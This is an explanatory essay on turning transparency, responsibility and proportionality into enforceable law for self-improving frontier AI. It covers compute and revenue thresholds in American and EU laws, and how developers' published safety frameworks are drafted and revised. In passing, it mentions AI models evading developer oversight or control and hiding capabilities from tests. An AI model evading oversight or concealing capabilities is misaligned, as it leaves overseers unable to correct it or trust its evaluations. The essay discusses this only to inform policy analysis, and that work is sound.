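# Governing self-improving AI: transparency, responsibility and proportionate control as legal duties

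## Self-improving AI and the three principles

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build even better ones. It was long a thought experiment, but it is now partly an engineering matter because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), use those models for some of their own research. Many governance frameworks respond with three principles: developers should be open about what they do, named people and companies should be responsible for it, and control should increase with the risk. Almost everyone can agree to these principles, but it is much harder to turn them into duties that a regulator can enforce against a company whose technology keeps changing while the regulator studies it.

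### How AI takes part in building AI

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers gather large amounts of text, code and images. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of that material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers show the model worked examples of the behaviour they want, then let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Testers measure what the model can do and where it misbehaves, and the company decides whether to sell it, use it in-house, or do both.

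Before paying for a large training run, staff at AI companies test many changes at small scale: a different mix of data, another way to score answers, a faster piece of code. They come up with ideas, write code to test them, and use the results to decide what to try next. AI systems can now do parts of this work. They write and debug code, design and run experiments, produce synthetic training data, analyse results and propose ideas. Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems do, with or without close human direction. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so the amount of this work it can do depends partly on how many chips it can pay for.

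Who directs the self-improvement matters a good deal. Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI giving his own views, distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical example of this; even people, who teach each new generation, do not design better brains for it. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that human researchers still specify most of the tasks and managers still set the objectives.

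The distinction is useful to a lawyer because it depends on who decides, and an inspector can at least ask about that. But it can be hard to apply, because a company could have a human sign off on every step while its AI systems do all the thinking beforehand. Ball wants people to stay in control in fact and not only in name, and an organisation chart won't show whether they do. "Weak" recursion also isn't necessarily slow. Ball, who opposes banning it, accepts that it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, including in fields where misuse could do large-scale damage.

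Rapid AI progress is a problem for law because legal procedures run on calendar time. Legislatures take months or years to pass an act, and annual inspections happen only once a year. If models improve at twice the old rate, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks likely of Anthropic's on well-specified tasks, an annual inspector has twice as much change to examine and sees it just as late. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this concern as $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, where $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ is what AI systems can do at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap $G$ widens when capability grows faster than control. They rightly caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, that safeguards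 may have margin to spare while the gap widens, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe. The formula therefore can't be used to measure the level of danger, but it does show that a law can stop working even when everyone obeys it, if the means of checking don't improve.

### The texts behind the principles

Four texts of very different standing set out the three principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are an open letter listing 23 short statements from a conference on beneficial AI. Early signatories, as GeekWire reported, included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) comes from an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, which revised it in 2023 and 2024. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture,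 adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further and adopted a treaty in May 2024. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the treaty's articles as they stood in March 2024.

Asilomar's principle 7, on transparency, applies only after an AI system has caused harm: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The OECD's principle 1.3 applies earlier. It calls for meaningful information about a system's capabilities and limitations, notice to people that they are dealing with AI, and enough detail for anyone harmed by an output to challenge it. Article 8 of the draft convention obliges states to have transparency and oversight requirements that fit the context and the risk.

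Much of this is written for cases where a member of the public faces a finished product, such as a loan applicant turned down by a bank's model. When a laboratory's model rewrites the laboratory's training code, there is no applicant and often no product yet. UNESCO comes closest to covering that case. It counts research and design as part of an AI system's life cycle, applies transparency to each stage, and allows that serious threats to human rights may require developers to share code or datasets. It also accepts that openness may have to be limited to protect privacy, safety or security. That conflict arises here because a full account of how a company speeds up its research would interest rivals and thieves.

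Asilomar principle 9 is weak on responsibility because it describes designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems' use, misuse and actions, and a stakeholder need not answer to anybody. Under the OECD's firmer principle 1.5, those who play an active part in a system's life cycle should be accountable for its proper functioning, according to their role, the context and the state of the art. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. The 2024 revision of the OECD principles added principle 1.4(b), under which people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

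One model may write the code that makes the next model dangerous. UNESCO says that states should ensure that responsibility for any stage of the life cycle can always be attributed to physical persons or existing legal entities, and that no AI system can replace ultimate human responsibility. This rules out blaming the model but leaves open whether the engineer who approved the code or the company that employs her should answer for it. Article 9 of the draft convention requires states to ensure "accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts" and also leaves that choice to them.

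Proportionality has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is that control should rise with risk. Asilomar principle 21 calls for risks to be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and Article 1 of the convention has states grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm. The second meaning limits power, in that a restriction must go no further than its purpose requires. A government that follows both adds safeguards as the danger grows, and stops when the burden of further safeguards would outweigh the protection they provide.

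### The proportionality test

UNESCO names proportionality as a principle and applies it both to the decision to use AI at all and to limits on human rights. Under paragraph 26, the AI method chosen should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, should not violate human rights, and should suit its context and rest on rigorous science. A frontier developer that hands research over to AI systems is deciding to use AI and, by UNESCO's standard, must justify that decision. UNESCO also says a human should make the final determination where a decision may be irreversible. Under paragraph 11, limits on human rights need a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

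Courts in many countries use a more detailed version of the paragraph 11 test when they review legislation, and a law on self-improving AI might have to pass it. If a statute authorised a rule that a person must approve every change an AI system makes to its successor's training code, for example, a court would apply the test in four steps.

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim. Keeping people in control of AI development, and so lowering the risk of mass casualties, qualifies easily. Shielding an established company from competitors does not.
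2. The measure must actually serve that aim. The approval rule is shaky here. If the system proposes thousands of changes a day, the reviewer will wave them through, and the rule will produce signatures without producing control.
3. The measure must be no stricter than needed, so no milder one would work as well. A developer might offer complete logs and an inspector who samples them. The government then has to show that sampling would miss something which prior approval would catch.
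4. The measure must cost less than it protects. Part of the cost here is slower safety work, because frontier companies, as Ball points out, rely on capable AI to monitor other AI systems, strengthen their computer security and study how models work internally.

A measure that fails any one of these steps falls, however good its purpose.

Step 4 is the hardest to apply to self-improving AI. A court weighing speed limits can use accident statistics, but no comparable data exist for strong recursion because, as far as anyone knows, it has never happened. The possible harm is enormous, and well-informed people disagree about its probability. A judge who requires solid proof of danger will strike down almost any precaution, while one who multiplies the harm by even a small probability will uphold almost any. The convention does not settle the matter. In its explanatory report, the Council of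 Europe (2024) leaves each state to decide how to balance the competing interests.

Measures that impose little burden and produce evidence, especially disclosure, therefore seem to have the best claim to come first. They pass step 4 on nearly any estimate of the risk, and they improve that estimate. But because of the speed problem, it may be too late for a stricter measure by the time the evidence arrives.

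### What turns a principle into a duty

None of the four texts binds a frontier developer directly. Signing the Asilomar list creates no legal obligation. The OECD describes its Recommendations as "not legally binding", but as a political commitment that it expects governments to do their best to meet. UNESCO's member states apply its text "on a voluntary basis". The convention binds only the states that ratify it. El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026) reported a ratification in May 2026, but the article attributes it to Spain in one line and to the European Union in another.

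Even a state that has ratified the treaty has considerable discretion. It must address the risks from private companies, but the Council of Europe explains that it may do so through voluntary measures, without new legislation. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Article 3 of the Council of Europe draft also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that a company keeps in-house to work on its next model, since the model is available to staff but not to the public. The drafters intended that, in principle, a system's design and development should also comply once the system reaches users, but the research will already have finished by then.

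A duty that a regulator can enforce has five elements: a person who is bound, a required act, a deadline or trigger, evidence, and a sanction. The European Union's rules on lorry drivers' hours have all five. A driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, so no one has to argue at the roadside about what adequate rest means. A recording device in the cab, the tachograph, shows whether the driver took the break, and the driver or the employer faces a penalty if the driver did not.

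Asilomar principle 22 is the one that addresses RSI by name, so it is the natural one to check in the same way. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that might bring "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

The sentence does not specify who is legally bound. Its grammatical subject is the AI system, which a court cannot fine. The designers and builders mentioned in Principle 9 are candidates, but a frontier model can have hundreds of them, some at other companies, and with recursive self-improvement one of the builders is another model.

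The wording also doesn't specify what a developer must do, although the word "strict" suggests that it does. Strict measures might mean cutting a system off from the internet, capping its computing power, or halting the work altogether. A developer that only keeps logs and one that takes all of these measures could both claim to comply.

The principle has something like a trigger, which depends on whether a system was designed to improve itself. A company might build a model for paying customers and later use it for its own research, without having designed it to improve itself. Read literally, the principle therefore excludes most weak recursion, including the kind now under way, and covers strong recursion, for which Ball finds almost no evidence. A more generous reading treats the company and its models together as the self-improving system, so the principle covers any frontier developer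 that uses its models this way. The word "rapidly" doesn't help to choose between these readings, because the text gives no rate and no baseline for measuring one.

Any requirement for evidence has to come from elsewhere in the list. Principle 6 calls for systems to be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and principle 7 calls for an explanation after harm. Neither obliges anyone to record what a model changed in its successor, and without that record an investigator may be unable to explain the harm. The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures, but there is no sanction for a signatory who ignores principle 22, beyond the risk of some embarrassment. This is only a mild criticism of the drafters, who wanted broad agreement on a possibility that still looked distant in 2017.

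A rule of a few lines would fill the gaps. Under it, a company that has trained a frontier model must not let that model change another model's training code until a named officer has approved the change. The company must keep the records for five years, show them to the regulator on request, and pay a fine for each breach. This rule is clumsy and has the weakness identified in the proportionality test above. But an inspector could find out that a company had broken it, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could break principle 22.

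There is a case for leaving principles vague. The Council of Europe explains that the convention's drafters deliberately kept its principles general so that states could apply them flexibly in rapidly changing contexts. General wording can also have legal effects. The law article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of human-rights standards. Detailed rules, meanwhile, become outdated. The approval rule just sketched covers training code, so it would miss a system that improves its successor by choosing the training data, and this gap would remain until the legislature amended the rule.

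## Which developers and models are covered

An enforceable duty has to specify whom it binds. Four laws and one bill now do this for frontier developers. All five use the amount of computation that goes into a model, and the American ones also sort companies by revenue or spending.

| Instrument | Date | Legal status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
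| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in California |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024 | Applicable since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | All providers of such models on the EU market, with more duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
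| US FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | A bill, not yet law | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending |

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act but objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity". She then signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the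 state's accredited colleges and universities.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in stages. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general start date. Under the Act, large developers must register from that day, but they need a published safety framework and an outside auditor only from 1 January 2028.

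Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a national framework. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further step in early September. If the bill passes, the three state laws may matter less, because it would also restrict state rules on the same subjects.

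The European rules apply more widely than the American ones. They cover any provider, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers whose models were on that market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it is these duties that are comparable to the American ones.

### Computation, revenue and spending

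Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. It is only a stand-in for danger, but a convenient one. When California's Department of Technology advises on the definitions in SB 53, which AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, how complicated that is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

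A computation threshold does fairly well on all of these. Engineers budget the computation before a training run begins, and an outsider who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate the total. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would fit the law's purpose better, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

The American texts count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial change. If a developer uses 6×10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 5×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.1×10²⁶ puts it over the threshold. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training such a model, so it can be covered before the model reaches the threshold.

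This total probably leaves out much automated AI research. Neither small-scale experiments nor the production of synthetic training data appears on the American list. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act does include synthetic data, but the Act may still leave out the experiments.

It is less clear whether the laws cover companies that adapt another company's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and adds 10²³ FLOP of its own. The combined total is well over the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computation, so the start-up is probably not covered. The Illinois and federal definitions omit that wording, so a regulator could at least argue that they cover the start-up.

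Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities, autonomy and number of users.

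The American states' second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the test by moving its research into a subsidiary with little revenue.

According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computation to train frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. The amended definition of a frontier model also omits the distillation provision.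 That seems a real loss, because distillation is one way to make a capable model with little computation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses spending to determine which developers are covered. The bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. To be covered, a developer has to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, each over the preceding 36 months and recalculated on the first day of every month. This suits a fast-moving industry better than California's test, which uses the previous calendar year.

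The bill's definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. California's text covers both direct and indirect control.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Every company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer under the bill, whatever its revenue. It must publish a model report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order restricting what the company does with a model. The model report includes risk assessments made under the company's safety framework, but the bill requires only larger developers to have one, so a small company's report could contain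 little about risk.

A large frontier developer has had revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the three years. It must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework;
- pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework;
- send the Under Secretary summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- register each year and pay a fee, without which it may not develop or operate a frontier model.

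The revenue figure works out to less than $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million, so spending mostly determines which developers are covered here.

The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. The main addition for these companies is continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. The verification organisation must judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must report at least every six months, and its assessment also covers internal use of models.

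The duties accumulate, so a very large developer must also meet those of the two lower tiers. A company that grows into a higher tier gets 90 days to comply, and longer while the system is new.

### Three invented developers

All three of these companies offer a model in the European Union and operate in California, New York and Illinois.

Alder is an established AI company. Its best model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP. Alder earned $8 billion last year, and over three years it has earned $15 billion and spent $30 billion on AI development.

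Birch is a well-funded research company that uses its model mainly to do more AI research. The model took 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train. Birch earned $40 million last year. Over three years, it earned $60 million and spent $4 billion.

Cedar has forty employees and unusually good methods. Its model took 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train and performs about as well as older models that took more than 10²⁶. Cedar has earned $8 million and spent $150 million over three years.

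| Regime | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
| FRONTIER Act (if passed) | Very large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |

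Alder is the company the drafters had in mind, and every regime puts it in the top group. Birch shows why a spending test is useful. Under the state laws, Birch must provide model reports and incident reports, but it doesn't need a safety framework or have to send anyone a summary of the risks from internal use, even though it mostly uses its models internally. The FRONTIER Act would require both the framework and the summary.

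But suppose Birch stops selling access and uses all its chips to build the next model. After three years its revenue is zero. It then falls into the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, however many billions it spends, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Most of the EU rules would probably stop applying too, since they depend on placing a model on the market. A company that only improves its own AI, funded by investors, would therefore have lighter duties than one that sells a chatbot. This is a bad result for laws meant to deal with RSI, and dropping the revenue condition from the federal tiers would fix part of it.

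Cedar escapes every American text, and only the lower European line catches it.

### Why a fixed computation line weakens

A computation threshold tracks capability only as long as a given capability requires about the same amount of computation. Better algorithms, data and training methods all reduce that amount, and AI research is largely a search for such improvements.

If the computation needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold after log 10 / log *r* years, which is about 2.1 years at threefold a year and 1.3 at sixfold. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026, when SB 53 came into force, would take 10²⁵ by early 2028 at the slower rate and by spring 2027 at the faster one. The capability would be just as dangerous, but a company could build it with a tenth of the computation that triggers the American laws.

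The lower European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only delays the point at which equally capable models fall outside the rules. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a competitor could reproduce Cedar's model with less compute than the threshold after about 15 months. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take about nine months.

The change matters because computation costs money. If a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million, which few small firms can afford. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

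These rates are very uncertain. Researchers can estimate them by taking models from different years with the same benchmark score and comparing how much computation each took to train. Companies often keep that amount secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Progress on a benchmark is also a poor guide to progress on a dangerous skill, because a new method may help greatly with programming and hardly at all with biology. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, so they would benefit Alder more than Cedar.

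Predicting a drop is much safer than predicting its date, and automated AI research makes the date even harder to extrapolate. Automation could speed up efficiency gains, or a shortage of chips for experiments could limit them. If efficiency improved threefold in the first year and sixfold a year after that, the tenfold drop would take about 1.7 years. At a steady 1.5-fold a year, it would take 5.7 years, until late 2031.

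A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, and some will use it on mediocre models that add little danger. The threshold can eventually burden companies that pose little risk and miss others that pose a lot.

### Small firms and dangerous models

The main argument for revenue and spending tests is that safety paperwork has fixed costs. Alder can easily afford a compliance department, but a framework, an auditor and quarterly risk summaries might absorb a significant share of Cedar's budget and push it out of the market. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The fourth step of the proportionality test supports this aim, since a rule that is expensive for a small firm and prevents little harm is hard to defend.

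The objection is that a small firm can have a dangerous model. A model that helps someone release a pathogen does the same harm whatever its developer's revenue, and a firm of forty people may have nobody working full-time to stop thieves copying the weights. Automated AI research strengthens the objection because a company that can rent enough chips may no longer need hundreds of researchers. In SB 53's findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

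The objection is partly wrong about the laws as written. A small company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must still produce model reports and incident reports under every American regime, so the revenue tests reduce its duties but don't remove them. But these duties don't protect against Cedar, which is below the computation threshold.

Covering Cedar would depend on officials changing the definitions or designating a particular model. The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can amend the threshold without new legislation and designate individual models that fall below it. But the AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Designation therefore suits a cheap model that matches today's most advanced models better than one that reproduces a dangerous ability they surpassed two years ago.

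State agencies have less power to update their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the computation threshold. Its first report recommending changes to the act is due in 2028, and the Illinois agency's first report is due by January 2029. If training efficiency triples each year from the start of 2026, training that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take less than 4×10²⁴ by January 2029.

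The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds. If better methods made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations catastrophically dangerous, the Under Secretary could publish that finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

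## Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

Developers covered by these laws must disclose a safety framework and model reports. A safety framework is a company's plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from all its frontier models. A model report describes one model's uses, risks and tests. The American statutes call them a "frontier AI framework" and a "transparency report". Several companies had published frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that these differed in their thresholds, how often the company would test, and what it promised to do about a bad result. Some provided for deleting a model's weights, while others provided only for pausing development.

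### What the documents must contain

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the test results;
4. reviewing tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
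5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

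Every frontier developer must publish a model report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only include the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Birch, the invented research company with little revenue, could therefore lawfully publish a report on a very capable model that doesn't mention its dangers.

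Release means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never requires a report. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public. Under the final text, companies instead send confidential summaries to a state office, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the late amendments.

The New York State Senate's text copies the ten topics but requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois uses California's wording and calls for the risk summaries to be machine-readable, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no separate, later start date for the model-report rules, so they seem to apply from January 2027. That is a year before a developer needs the framework whose assessments the report should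 summarise.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Signatories must submit their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

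| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months |
| After a change | If material, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |

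Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request further information and access to models. The American public gets a longer document than the European public does, but has no power to request more information.

### How publication creates a duty

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If it breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Legislature's analysis. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

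All three states also ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

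The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but in all three states the civil penalty for breaking it applies only to large ones. If Birch lied about its model's dangers, it would break the law, but the attorney general would need another statute to fine it.

The duty can constrain a large developer in practice. Suppose Alder, the invented market leader, promises in its framework that outsiders will test each new model's ability to do AI research unsupervised before staff use the model widely. If Alder skips the test, it has broken its framework. If it then announces that the test took place, it has also made a false statement. Company emails might prove both.

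If Alder had promised only that it "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate", it could skip the test and still truthfully claim full compliance. The developer writes the standard by which the state judges it, and it risks a fine only if it makes that standard precise. SB 53 sets no minimum quality for any of the ten topics. New York's "in detail" wording may help a little, since a prosecutor could argue that a vague framework doesn't comply.

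Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most companies use phrases like these for important actions such as pausing development. Working at the non-profit SaferAI, they scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

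Those numbers measure what companies promise in writing, not whether they keep those promises, so the study doesn't show how many companies comply with SB 53. Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power is also demanding. The more useful figure is probably 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on each criterion. The median company could triple its score by adopting practices that already exist, so the immaturity of the science can't explain all of the vagueness.

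Developers see an advantage in writing their own frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". When it endorsed the bill, it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the bill vetoed in 2024. Flexibility is useful because a test fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. But a law could leave the choice of tests to developers and still require each one to name its tests and say what result would make it stop.

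### Checking Anthropic's framework against SB 53

Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition claimed, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement of SB 315, that the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, is a fair test of how much a reader can verify. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major developer. The framework was in its fourth version by July 2026.

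| SB 53 topic | What a reader can verify | What a reader cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The content of any public standard it cites | Whether staff follow it |
| Thresholds and tests | That the plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control | Whether the tests would find a capability the model hides |
| Safeguards | That the plan describes them | How well they work against a determined attacker |
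| Review before use | What the text requires of reviewers | What reviewers saw, and whether they ever refused |
| Outside assessors | Their reported role in each model report | What the company kept from them |
| Updates | The list of changes | The changes themselves, because earlier texts are gone |
| Security of weights | Written commitments | Whether a thief could get in |
| Incidents | That the plan covers the company's response | Whether it responded that way, since incident reports are confidential |
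| Internal governance | Which roles the text names | Whether those people can overrule a product launch |
| Internal use | What the text promises | The assessments, which go confidentially to the state |

The framework's coverage is fairly good. The risks that Bloomberg Government lists touch all three parts of the statutory definition: help with weapons, autonomous crime, and escape from control. But a reader can mostly verify only what the framework says. Checking nearly everything in the right-hand column requires access to staff, records or the model itself.

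The row on updates differs from the others because Anthropic could fix the problem by keeping old versions online. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosted them. Anthropic provides an itemised changelog, which is more than SB 53 requires, but readers cannot check it without those versions.

Anthropic also has a separate, older document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's transparency hub lists the policy and the compliance framework under one heading, on a page about voluntary commitments. If only the compliance framework is the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 enforces, Anthropic may face no penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy. The statute defines a framework broadly enough that a prosecutor could argue the scaling policy also counts, and the ban on misleading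 statements about risk management should apply to both documents.

### When the framework changes

A company can rewrite its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version. The act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. A company whose models improve month by month could use those 30 days to relax a safeguard and use a new model widely before any outsider knows the rule has changed.

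They may not learn much from the required justification either. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction.

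Eight of the revisions came with such an account. Let $M$ be the number of material changes in them, $S$ the number the account left out, and $P$ the number it identified only in part, often by naming a general class of commitments. The share of silent changes is then

$$\text{strict} = \frac{S+P}{M} = \frac{118+134}{392} \approx 64\%, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M} = \frac{118}{392} \approx 30\%.$$

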